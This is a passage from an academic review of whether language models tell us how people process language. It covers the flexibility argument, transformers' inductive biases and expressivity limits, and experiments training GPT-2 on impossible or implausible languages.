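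Researchers can also unintentionally make a match more likely by trying several ways of comparing a model with people. Any comparison needs a rule for converting what the model does into something measurable in people, which *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls a linking hypothesis. The rule might relate surprisal to reading time, the distance between two internal vectors to judgements of similarity, or the length of a model's written reasoning to effort. Researchers must also choose details such as which layer to examine and how to word the prompt, and a fit under one choice can disappear under another. If a model with a different mechanism has a 10% chance of matching people under each of ten independent choices, the chance that it matches under at least one is 65%. If a researcher reports only the best result, that result belongs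 between the top two rows of the table, not in the bottom row.

### Fixed weights make definite predictions

Defenders of language models can accept all of this but deny that it applies to a trained network. The transformer architecture is flexible, but training sets the weights, and a network with fixed weights gives one set of probabilities for any sentence. Likewise, four points fix the curve at the start of this section. If its heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 4, 9 and 16, its height at x = 5 must be 25. If the fourth height is 17 instead, the height at x = 5 must be 29. The curve was guaranteed to fit the four points, but its prediction for the fifth can be wrong.

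Orr and colleagues draw the same distinction in their critique of Centaur, describing the underlying architecture as able to approximate any function and the finished model as frozen. They use this to argue that Centaur cannot learn as people do, but it also means that a trained model makes particular predictions even though its architecture could have learned to make others. The blog post *LLMs and Human Cognition* separates learning from processing in a similar way. A transformer might learn language very differently from a child, and be able to learn systems that no child could, yet process English much as an adult does once it is trained. Piantadosi, who regards language models as theories of language, compares them to models of hurricanes, which scientists also use to formalise and compare theories by tuning the numbers in a model (quoted in Wilcox 2025, *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*).

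The training data strengthen this defence, because developers train language models on text and do not adjust the weights to match reading times or brain scans. The cognitive scientist Richard Lewis studies how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier word as it processes a sentence. According to the University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, these patterns predict how long readers' eyes rest on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do this.

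Flexibility now counts in the models' favour, because a learner that could have acquired almost any pattern could also have made predictions unrelated to human reading. If nobody steered it towards the reading data, a match seems improbable without some shared cause, and the bottom row of the table seems the right one. Researchers still adjust a few numbers to convert surprisal into milliseconds, and many more to fit a linear map to brain recordings, so this reasoning is stronger for reading times than for brain data. It gives little support to Centaur, which learned from the same kind of choices that it predicts.

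Trained models can also fail, as Roberts and Pashler require. When people misread an ambiguous sentence, they often go back and reread part of it. The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes experiments in which readers spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part of a sentence, while the largest prediction from a language model was 29 milliseconds. The models predicted pauses at unexpected words well when readers kept moving forward. Models that could fit anything would not have underestimated rereading time by a factor of 20, so they passed a real test when they predicted forward reading well.

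### Text as a record of human behaviour

The weak point in this defence is its assumption that nobody steered the model towards human behaviour. People wrote the training text, and their memory, habits and expectations influenced what they wrote. Futrell and Mahowald themselves describe language models as models of the stream of language that people produce and understand. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training models on brain recordings, points out that present methods, including the later stages of training in which people rate a model's answers, depend on observable human actions and give the models no access to the processes behind them. A model can therefore learn human patterns without sharing the processes that produce them in people.

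Suppose a curve fitted to a town's daily temperatures also predicts how many people visit the swimming pool. This works because the weather affects both, not because the curve is flexible, since nobody fitted it to the number of visitors. But nothing in the curve corresponds to a person deciding to go for a swim. In the same way, a word that is unusual in its context will surprise a reader and get a low probability from a model that has learned from similar text, whatever steps each of them uses. A model may even copy mistakes such as "the keys to the cabinet is", since people sometimes write them.

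How much this weakens the evidence depends on how much of the human pattern is visible in text. Word frequency and predictability are highly visible, so a model with a different mechanism has a good chance of matching their effects on reading, and evidence from these effects belongs near the top of the table. The time a confused reader needs to recover leaves little trace in a finished text. If a model predicted that time accurately, copying would be a poor explanation, but the models' error on rereading is large, as we would expect if they were copying.

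Some critics go further and say that a language model models only its training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) attributes this view to the computer scientist Csaba Veres and disagrees with it. A compressed image file is meant to reproduce one picture, whereas training is meant to produce a model that generalises to new text from the same language. An experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, cited by Futrell and Mahowald, supports this. They trained neural networks on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject, so the networks never saw a sentence such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The text was equally consistent with two rules, that the verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. The second rule would give *are* in that sentence, but the networks preferred *is*, as people do. They could not have copied that choice from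 examples, so something in how they learn must have favoured it. People may favour it for a different reason, but the experiment rules out the simplest version of the critics' view, that the networks only copy their training text.

### What would count against the flexibility argument?

Critics can apply Roberts and Pashler's test to the flexibility argument too. Since Luo, Ramscar and Love hold that transformers may or may not converge with people "depending on their training", they can explain a match by the predictability of language and a mismatch by the model's lack of human constraints. The argument is compatible with both the forward models' slightly closer match with human difficulty in 2024 and the lack of a significant difference in the 2025 rerun, and it would also have been compatible with the opposite result.

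The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2019) discusses the same difficulty in the history of science, where researchers can often save a theory by changing a background assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated. Later in the century, an experiment failed to detect the ether, the substance through which light was thought to travel. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the ether theory by proposing an effect of exactly the size needed to explain the failure. The Neptune proposal gave astronomers a place to look for something new. The phrase "depending on their training" will be more like the Neptune proposal if researchers who use it state in advance which kinds of training make a model resemble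 people.

The modest form of the flexibility argument claims only that a match is likely even without a shared mechanism, so it doesn't need to predict whether a given model will match. This likelihood is the 0.8 in the table. Researchers can estimate it by training many learners that work in different ways on the same text and counting how many match people on a given measure. Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, across architectures, amounts of training and versions of a model with a component removed, because a match in one model shows at most that such a match is possible. They also recommend simple baselines, such as models that count short word sequences.

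Four predictions would make the argument testable:

| If flexibility explains the match with people | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Capable learners with different internal steps match people about equally well after training on the same text | Only learners with a particular human-like feature, such as a tight memory limit, match well on new data |
| Transformers learn artificial languages unlike human ones as easily as real ones, when the languages are equally predictable | Transformers consistently need more data for the unlike ones, even at large sizes |
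| Human patterns appear in a model only if the training text contains traces of them | The patterns still appear after researchers have removed the traces |
| Models diverge from people where behaviour leaves little trace in text | Models predict such behaviour accurately without any fitting to it |

We already have some evidence on three of these predictions. The failure to predict rereading agrees with the fourth. Ahuja and colleagues' result counts against the third, at least for subject-verb agreement, and the models' trouble with permuted text in the 2025 rerun counts against the second. Luo and colleagues can answer that they claim only that models can learn a wide range of patterns, but then they need to say how wide.

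Their explanation of why models differ from people suggests a further test. If the difference arises because people have limited memory and must process speech in real time, imposing similar limits on a model should bring its errors closer to people's, and making the model larger should not. Hou and colleagues' finding that larger models are not consistently closer to people agrees with the second half of this prediction. Testing the first half requires models that differ only in the limits researchers impose on them.

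## How flexible is a transformer?

The premise of the flexibility argument is that a transformer can learn to predict any data with enough structure. People who call transformers flexible can mean three different things.

| Kind of flexibility | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Does any setting of the weights do the task? | Mathematical proofs |
| Learnability | Does training on a realistic amount of data find such a setting? | Training runs on controlled data |
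| Breadth | In how many fields have engineers built a transformer that works? | Systems for weather, proteins and code |

The argument holds that a transformer would succeed with language whether or not it worked as people do. That depends on what a transformer is likely to learn, and not only on what it could represent, because training may never find the parameter settings that a task requires. Yet Luo and colleagues support the premise mainly with the range of tasks transformers do well, citing weather prediction and protein design.

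A transformer that designs proteins needs no mechanism specific to human language, so a transformer's success with language may not depend on one either. But the fields on the list are not a random sample of possible data. Engineers choose the fields, decide how to cut the data into tokens, and seldom publicise their failures. The fields may also share features that suit transformers. For example, the most useful information is often close by in both weather and text. Code is an especially weak example of data unlike human language, because people designed programming languages and, as Futrell and Mahowald point out, drew on formal linguistics for their grammars.

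### What a transformer can represent

Theorists study capacity with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. A network has the capacity for a formal language if some setting of its weights lets it accept every string in the set and reject all others.

Two formal languages have been central to this question. PARITY contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Working out whether "not not not wearing a tie" means wearing a tie is a parity problem. 2DYCK contains strings of correctly nested brackets of two types, such as ([ ]) but not ([ ) ]. It is a simple model of clauses inside clauses, as in "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired", where each verb must pair with the right noun.

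Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle PARITY or 2DYCK reliably once the strings are long enough. The proof for ordinary attention relies on attention being an average over symbols. If the weight is spread evenly, each symbol contributes a tenth of the result in a string of 10 and a thousandth in a string of 1,000. Trained networks can concentrate their attention on a few symbols, but Hahn showed that the effect of changing one symbol still shrinks in proportion to the length of the string. In PARITY, changing one symbol always reverses the answer, so on long strings the network gives almost the same output for "even" and "odd", and its predictions fall to chance. In 2DYCK, it ends up guessing whether some closing brackets should be round or square. Each guess has a surprisal of 1 bit, whereas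 an ideal learner would have none, because the earlier brackets determine the type.

Hahn also studied hard attention, a simplified version in which each operation looks only at the highest-scoring position. The proof fixes a small fraction of the symbols so that they capture all the attention. The output then depends on a limited number of symbols, however long the string is, and changing any of the others has no effect on it.

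These limits matter less for human language than they first seem to, because they concern long strings, and a transformer may do well on short ones. People also rarely nest clauses deeply, because they run out of memory. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that transformers can recognise and generate nested brackets if the nesting has a maximum depth. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, extended this kind of result to grammars with many types of phrase. They constructed transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, whereas memorising the sentences would take a number of neurons that grows exponentially. However, they set the weights by hand, so their result leaves open whether training would find such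 a solution.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes later work that also places transformers among the standard classes of computational problems. A transformer that answers immediately, and whose internal numbers have realistic precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel steps, using a reasonable number of gates that compute *and*, *or*, *not* and *majority*. PARITY is in this class, and a transformer can compute it if the network grows with the input. This agrees with Hahn's result, which applies to networks of fixed size.

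Transformers are more flexible when they write intermediate tokens and read them back, a procedure known as chain of thought. If the number of these tokens can grow as a polynomial of the input length, one idealised type of transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can imitate any computer program.

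The proof of this last result supplies the weights, but a real network has to find them by training on examples, so the result does not show that a transformer can learn everything. Kolaitis and Sengupta themselves say that relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge.

### Why a network that can fit anything still has preferences

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the difference between capacity and learnability. They trained image-recognition networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. When the same kind of network was trained on the correct labels, it classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly, although it could have memorised those labels too and done no better than chance on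 new photographs.

Since both solutions fit the training data, something other than the data must have favoured the one that generalises. Machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns to others that fit its data equally well. Suppose a learner is given four points that lie on a straight line. Infinitely many wavy curves also pass through them. A learner with a hard bias might be able to draw only straight lines, so it would fail if the true pattern were curved. A learner with a soft bias can draw any curve, but it chooses the straight line unless further points rule it out.

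Futrell and Mahowald describe how deep learning overturned statisticians' expectation that a learner without hard limits would memorise its data and generalise badly. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. Once the network is large enough to memorise all its training data, the error often starts to fall again, a pattern called double descent. Futrell and Mahowald favour the explanation that larger networks have a stronger soft bias towards simple solutions, which comes largely from how training adjusts the weights.

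This weakens the comparison with epicycles, which could reproduce many paths, none more easily than another. A transformer can also reproduce a great many patterns, but it learns some much more easily than others. Its success with language is therefore partly due to how well the patterns it learns easily match those found in language.

### Preferences that suit language

Futrell and Mahowald discuss two preferences that transformers may share with human languages. One is for functions of low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one symbol of the input changes. There are 10,240 ways to pick a string of ten 0s and 1s and change one of its symbols. All of them change the answer to "Is the number of 1s even?", so that function has the highest possible sensitivity. Only 20 change the answer to "Are all the symbols 1s?", so that function has very low sensitivity.

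For any fixed length, a large enough transformer can represent the even-number function, but training rarely finds it. Futrell and Mahowald cite Hahn and Rofin's (2024) explanation that any weights that compute a highly sensitive function are brittle, so a slight change makes them compute a less sensitive one. Because training makes many slight changes, it is unlikely to arrive at such weights. Human languages also seem to avoid sensitive rules. No known language accepts a word only if it contains an odd number of some sound, though such a rule would be easy to state. Repeated negation is an exception, but people rarely use it and find it hard to follow.

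The other preference is for information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to be close together. English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", and one proposed reason is that *brown* and *box* predict each other better than *big* and *box* do. Across languages, grammatically related words are closer together than they would be in randomly generated grammars. Models such as GPT-2 learn text more easily when it has information locality, which Futrell and Mahowald attribute to training on next-token prediction. Luo and colleagues found the same preference in their 2025 rerun, where permuted text was much harder to learn than reversed text.

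Neither preference is specific to language. Both could also help with weather maps or photographs, where nearby measurements are related and changing one of them rarely changes the whole picture. The preferences are therefore poor evidence that a transformer has a human-like mechanism for language. But they do show that a transformer is not equally ready to learn everything, so the premise is false if taken literally.

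Researchers can also change a transformer's preferences. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, first trained GPT-2-sized networks on an artificial language of 500 symbols, and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. There were four artificial languages:

- nested brackets, in which each closing bracket matched the most recent open one
- crossing brackets, in which pairs could overlap, with the same typical distance between partners as in the nested language
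- random symbols that repeated in blocks of ten
- random symbols with no structure.

Networks that started with crossing brackets reached the lowest perplexity on the Wikipedia text, followed by nested brackets, repetition, and random symbols. The order was the same for all three human languages. Adding 1% of crossing brackets to the nested ones also significantly improved performance.

Many linguists regard nesting as the essential feature of human language, so the advantage of crossing brackets is surprising. It may be due to something transformers lack, rather than something children need to learn language. But the experiment shows that how well networks with the same architecture learn the same text can depend on their earlier training, so transformers do not have one fixed degree of flexibility.

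### Word order or sentence structure?

English questions are a classic test of a learner's preferences. To turn "The boy will win" into a question, a speaker moves *will* to the front. A learner could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule), or to move the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). Most simple sentences fit both. But for "The boy who can swim will win", the hierarchical rule gives "Will the boy who can swim win?", while the linear rule gives "Can the boy who swim will win?" English-speaking children do not adopt the linear rule, and many linguists have taken this as evidence that children are born expecting hierarchical rules.

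Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2018) gave this problem to the older recurrent networks. The networks received statements from a small fragment of English and had either to copy them or to turn them into questions. Every example question fitted both rules. Statements such as the one about the swimming boy appeared only in the copying task, and the researchers then tested whether the networks could turn them into questions. The results were mixed. Some types of recurrent network tended towards the hierarchical rule, and they did so more often when the fragment included subject-verb agreement. In their reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald summarise the result more simply, as networks learning the linear rule.

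Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025), whose experiment on subject-verb agreement came up earlier, trained transformers on the same data but varied what the networks had to predict. Some networks were given a statement and scored only on the question they produced from it. Others were trained as language models, so they had to predict every word of both the statement and the question. The first group often failed to learn the hierarchical rule, while the language models learned it consistently.

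This is likely because the statements contain indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule for questions. A network can predict statements better if it tracks which words form the subject, and once it does, the rule is easy to state. Futrell and Mahowald link this to Bayesian accounts of learning, in which a learner favours the simplest grammar that explains everything it has heard, including sentences that are not questions.

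Both rules fit the example questions, so the learner's biases determined which one it learned, and those biases depend on the training objective as well as the architecture. The learner arrived at the same rule as people, which is some evidence that the two are similar. But the test has only two likely outcomes, so a learner quite unlike a child could settle on the hierarchical rule about half the time by chance. Using the figures in the previous section, such a match would raise confidence in a shared mechanism from 50% to about 64%.

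### Can a model trained on strings know more than strings?

Some critics, including Bolhuis and colleagues in *Large language models are not about natural language*, think that a probabilistic model of word strings cannot acquire this kind of structure. Futrell and Mahowald call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is that language is a system of structures, LLMs are statistical models of strings, and string statistics cannot capture grammar, as Chomsky concluded in 1957.

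Chomsky's evidence was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody would have expected to find it in a text. Raw probability is a bad guide to grammar even in a neural network. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because the words in the second sentence are rarer. This is why the agreement tests described earlier compare *is* and *are* after the same words.

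But a probabilistic model can have structure. Hahn's test strings came from a probabilistic, recursive grammar. At each step, the grammar either stops or produces a pair of brackets and repeats the process inside and after the pair, and each option has a fixed probability. A learner trained on strings may also represent more than strings. Children learn from sound waves, and nobody concludes that they know only acoustics. Chomsky aimed his argument at models that count short word sequences, which would have no basis for choosing between the two question rules in a kind of sentence they had never seen.

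Futrell and Mahowald leave open how much structure a given LLM has. They concede that the structures inside models can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. Their reply defeats an argument that LLMs could not have grammatical knowledge, but experiments are needed to show that a particular model has it.

The string-statistics objection is also in some tension with the flexibility argument, although the same critics use both. The objection is that LLMs are too weak to learn the structure of language, whereas the flexibility argument is that they are so powerful that their learning it tells us little. A learner could be too weak in some respects and too powerful in others, but evidence that transformers learn reversed text does not help show that they miss hierarchical structure.

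### Is any learner general?

Luo and colleagues think LLMs may be "general learning machines". In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski object to calling even the biases of such machines "general". They argue that soft biases rest on hidden hard ones, such as a fixed set of patterns the network can compute and assumptions about how the data were sampled. Low sensitivity and information locality depend on the model and the task, so in their view these biases are as specialised as those linguists propose, though in a different way.

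Futrell and Mahowald answer that this use of the terms makes them trivial, since no learner can consider patterns that are impossible to compute, and every learner's biases depend on how it is built. In cognitive science, a learner is domain-general if its biases do not restrict it to a single domain such as language, and transformers meet that definition. Futrell and Mahowald are right about the usual meaning. But Heinz and Rawski also point out that, however the terms are defined, a bias helps only to the extent that it matches the task, so anyone who credits a bias with a model's success has to show that match. For the flexibility argument, this means that a transformer can be domain-general and still be bad at learning many kinds of data.

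In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) consider several meanings of "general learner". A learner with no biases could only reproduce its training data, because data alone never determine what comes next. Some learners can in theory approach any language in a certain set, but the proofs allow unlimited training. One network's success at several tasks also doesn't show that it does them all in the same way. A large network could contain two separate smaller ones and a switch that sends each input to the right one, and from the outside it would look like a single general learner.

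They then ask whether an LLM is at least an ordinary learner, like one a researcher might pick at random. They think not, because engineers have optimised LLMs in two ways. Training adjusts each model's weights, and companies and academics also compare models on standard tests and keep the designs that score best. Over the years this has worked like natural selection, with performance on language as one measure of fitness. When an LLM learns a rule of grammar, part of the reason may be that designers kept architectures that learn such rules.

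Chemla and Nefdt conclude that we can learn little from either the similarities or the differences between LLMs and people about which biases people need to learn language. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. They treat the success of LLMs as weak evidence because transformers would learn almost anything, while Chemla and Nefdt treat it as weak evidence because engineers selected LLMs to be good at language. On either view, we would expect fluent text whether or not the model works as people do.

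The selection argument cannot explain everything. Engineers did not select the original transformer for its skill with proteins, or GPT-2 for its ability to learn text backward. LLMs also generalise from ordinary text in ways that no English speaker would. Chemla and Nefdt describe searches for the best way to ask a model for the capital of a country. These searches found strings of apparent nonsense that worked better than the English question. Nobody taught the models these strings or selected the models for responding to them.

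Chemla and Nefdt propose testing whether language is easy for learners in general by randomly sampling learners with no particular bias towards language, training them on the input that children receive, and seeing how many learn as people do. They knew of no one who had tried this. Until someone does, the evidence supports a narrower premise than the flexibility argument's original one: transformers can learn many kinds of data unlike human language, provided that nearby items help predict each other and that changing a single symbol seldom changes everything.

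## Do language models learn languages that people cannot?

The most direct test of a transformer's flexibility is to train it on a language that no child could learn. If it learns that language as easily as English, the flexibility argument gains support. If it learns English more easily, some of its learning biases match ours, and its success with English becomes slightly better evidence about how people process language.

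Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull treated the answer as settled when they wrote in *The New York Times* in March 2023 that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Testing this claim requires evidence of both what the models can learn and what people cannot, and so far researchers have much more evidence about the models.

### Impossible, implausible and unattested

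Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it as a native language. The idea comes from Chomsky's theory of universal grammar, which holds that all human languages follow a set of innate principles. Chemla and Nefdt quote Chomsky's 1991 remark that anyone who knows something about these principles can design languages that people could not learn. The usual example is a rule that counts words, such as "put the verb's ending four words after the verb". Linguists have found no such rule in any language. Human languages place words by constituents, groups of words that act as a unit, such as "his very messy bookshelf".

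An implausible language goes against a strong tendency among the world's languages. Most languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, also have prepositions ("in the house"). Languages that put the object first, such as Japanese, tend to have postpositions ("the house in"). *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) classes a language that mixes the two patterns as implausible. A child could probably learn such a language, but few communities speak anything like it.

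An unattested language, one that linguists have never found, may still be learnable by people. There are 24 ways to order a determiner, a number, an adjective and a noun, and no known language uses the order noun, number, determiner, adjective ("books three the interesting"). This may be because of how people learn or because of an accident of history. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) gives the absurd example of a version of English in which speakers say every sentence four times. A child could presumably learn it, so a model that learned it would not show that models differ from people.

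Linguists disagree about whether English with every sentence reversed counts as an impossible language. Reversal keeps each constituent together, since "his very messy bookshelf" becomes "bookshelf messy very his". In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) grant that fully reversed English might be syntactically plausible. They and Ziv and colleagues still count it as impossible because reversal disrupts how pronouns refer. For example, "Mary lost her keys" becomes "keys her lost Mary", which puts *her* before *Mary*. But ordinary English sometimes allows this order too, as in "In her room, Mary slept". The backward-text experiment is therefore weaker evidence about impossible languages than some commentators suppose, although Luo and colleagues (2024) also reversed the letters within words.

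The table shows how the main alterations researchers have used change a sentence from Kallini and colleagues' paper. The examples move whole words, but most of the experiments moved tokens.

| Alteration | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy bookshelf | English |
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy his He bookshelf cleans very | No word order to learn |
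| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | very He bookshelf his cleans messy | Impossible |
| Fixed shuffle within groups of three words | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Impossible |
| Neighbouring words swapped | cleans He very his bookshelf messy | Impossible |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | Impossible |
| First and third words swapped | his cleans He very messy bookshelf | Impossible |
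| Words after a randomly placed marker R reversed | He cleans R bookshelf messy very his | Impossible |
| Whole sentence reversed | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Disputed |
| Singular marker S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | Impossible |
| Object before verb, otherwise English | He his very messy bookshelf cleans | Implausible |
| Noun before determiner and adjective | He cleans bookshelf his very messy | Unattested |

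### The first experiments

The 2023 essay linked its claim to a single study, *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020). Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural sentence structures, such as partly reversed sentences, and found that the networks learned to match verbs to their subjects in number. They also found that largely the same weights handled the natural and the unnatural structures, and concluded that the networks' knowledge was unlike a person's. The study shows that a recurrent network can learn agreement in an unnatural language, but not that a transformer would learn such a language as easily as English.

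Kallini and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. For each altered version of an English corpus, they trained five models from different random starting points and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. Some alterations add material, such as the marker R, which is hard to predict because its position is random. They compared these with a version of English that had the same marker but no other change.

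Every altered language had higher perplexity than unaltered English or the matching control, but the size of the difference varied widely. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that were fixed for each sentence length. Shuffles within small groups were easier, and their perplexity came closer to that of English as the groups got smaller. The reversed languages were much closer still, and the languages with counting rules differed only minimally from their control.

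Perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide trouble with a single rule. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the surprisal of the agreement marker alone. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came directly after the verb. It was higher when the marker came four places later, and it tended to be higher when the rule counted words rather than tokens. GPT-2 learned the counting rules, but less well than the rule that placed the marker directly after the verb.

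Kallini and colleagues also examined how the models computed agreement. They ran each model on a sentence with a singular subject and on one with a plural subject, copied activations from the plural run into the singular run, and checked whether the model then predicted the plural marker. In all the models, information about the subject's number stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer and then moved to the last position before the marker. The model with the adjacent marker reached nearly perfect scores on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. So GPT-2 learned the unnatural rule more slowly than the natural one but applied both in much the same way.

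The architecture may explain why the recurrent networks appeared to cope so well. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, small GPT-2 models did much worse on reversed English than on English, while recurrent networks showed minimal differences between English and its altered versions. One altered version placed the negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even. On this version, GPT-2 did worse than on English with a small set of simple sentences, but almost equally well with a larger, more varied corpus. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could account for some of these differences.

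### From English to other languages

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the test in 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in the English version, so that no language had easier content than another. For each language, they trained GPT-2 small on the natural text and on reordered versions, with three runs each.

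Natural text had the lowest average perplexity at every stage of training in 11 of the 12 languages. In Italian, the exception, text with neighbouring tokens swapped had a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant (p = .353). In several languages, including French and Portuguese, the advantage of natural text shrank or lost significance later in training.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether perplexity could separate all the natural languages from all the altered ones. A simple classifier scored an F1 of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because each language had its own tokenizer, and perplexities per token are hard to compare across tokenizers.

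Yang and colleagues also tried reordering only the noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. Perplexity was slightly lower for the reordered versions than for natural text, even when no known language uses the new order. They suggest that this is because they imposed one order on every noun phrase, which makes text easier to predict, whereas real languages make exceptions. For example, English usually puts the number before the adjective, but people also say "a beautiful five days".

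A more targeted test showed a preference for attested orders that perplexity had not shown. Yang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of their noun phrases, and counted how often each model gave a higher probability to the order it was trained on. In all four languages, models trained on the natural language did this more often than models trained on either of the two unattested orders.

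Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast with implausible languages. They trained GPT-2 small and a masked language model on 100 million words of English or Japanese Wikipedia text. A masked language model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They also trained the models on altered versions of each corpus, each of which reversed one of five typical word orders, such as that of verb and object or of preposition and noun phrase. By the end of training, perplexity was significantly higher than with the original text for only one of the ten altered corpora, English with the object before the verb. But when the models had to choose between the right and wrong order in pairs of sentences, those trained on real English or Japanese did significantly better in all ten comparisons.

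The significance tests make this evidence look stronger than it is. The 72 scores for each language came from six training runs, measured 12 times each, and repeated measurements of one run are not independent. The altered text also contained errors. A program had to work out each sentence's grammar before reordering it, and when linguists checked the results, about a quarter of the verb-object swaps in English were wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these errors could explain some or all of the difference.

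Ziv and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-2 small on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The alterations were two kinds of shuffle, a partial reversal, a full reversal, a swap of the first and third tokens, and a marker three tokens after each verb. In most of the 54 comparisons, the perplexity curves for natural and altered text almost coincided. The natural language was easier in 28, about as many as expected by chance (p = .892).

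The results varied widely between alterations. Natural text was easier than text with neighbouring tokens swapped in eight of nine languages, but easier than fully reversed text and text with the first and third tokens swapped in only two languages each. For the other three alterations combined, it was easier in 16 of 27 comparisons. Full reversal is the disputed case, and swapping two tokens at the start of a sentence leaves most of it unchanged. The weak effect of shuffling whole sentences is the hardest result to reconcile with the earlier studies, because Kallini and colleagues had found this to be among the most difficult alterations.

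Unlike the other teams, Ziv and colleagues treated each word as one token instead of splitting rare words, and they left out the gradual start to training. They argue that such choices should not reverse the result if ease of learning explains which languages exist. That is a fair challenge to conclusions based on small differences in perplexity. But a model that had learned little beyond word frequencies would also do equally well on natural and shuffled text, because shuffling does not change the frequencies. Ziv and colleagues did not test the models' grammar, so their results do not rule out this explanation. Their computing time, about 81 hours at roughly an hour per model, also implies that they trained only one model on each of the 81 training sets.

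All these experiments used small models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, larger models learned altered English better, so today's LLMs may be more flexible than GPT-2 small.

### Can probabilities identify an impossible sentence?

The experiments described so far trained a new model for each language. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) instead tested eight models that had already learned English. Each of 50 ordinary sentences had four variants. For example, "John was craving a glass of cold water" might instead end in *cold beer* (less common), *water cold* (ungrammatical), *cold tears* (an odd thing to want) or *cold laptops* (nonsensical).

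*Water cold* did not have the highest surprisal, as it should have if surprisal showed whether a sentence was grammatical. For all eight models, it was more surprising than *cold beer* but less surprising than *cold laptops*. For seven of them, it did not differ significantly from *cold tears*. Leivada and colleagues conclude that surprisal responds to many kinds of oddity and cannot by itself identify a violation of grammar. They compare the earlier practice to detecting too much salt from a diner's look of disgust, which could equally come from too much oregano.

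This is a good reason not to read surprisal as a measure of grammaticality, but it has little bearing on whether models can learn impossible languages. Leivada and colleagues call an expression impossible if it breaks the rules of the language in question. By that definition *water cold* is impossible in English, yet Spanish regularly puts the noun first, as they note. A model could be bad at telling a grammatical error from a strange idea and still have much more difficulty learning a language whose rules depend on counting words than learning a natural language.

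### What the counting experiment leaves out

The counting languages come closest to Chomsky's claim, because he and many other linguists hold that grammar never counts words. In the experiment by Kallini and colleagues, the marker came either directly after the verb or four words later. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that these two languages differ not only in counting but also in how far the marker is from the verb. A learner might find the second harder simply because of the distance.

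According to Hunter, linguists have never been struck by the fact that languages prefer neighbouring words to distant ones. They have been struck by how languages link distant words, which they do by constituents and never by counting. A fair test would therefore put the marker at a distance in both languages. Hunter suggests comparing a marker four words after the verb with a marker at the end of the object:

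| English | Counting rule | Constituent rule |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans the bookshelf with glee | He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He cleans it with a big red broom | He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He cleans the bookshelf that is messy | He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

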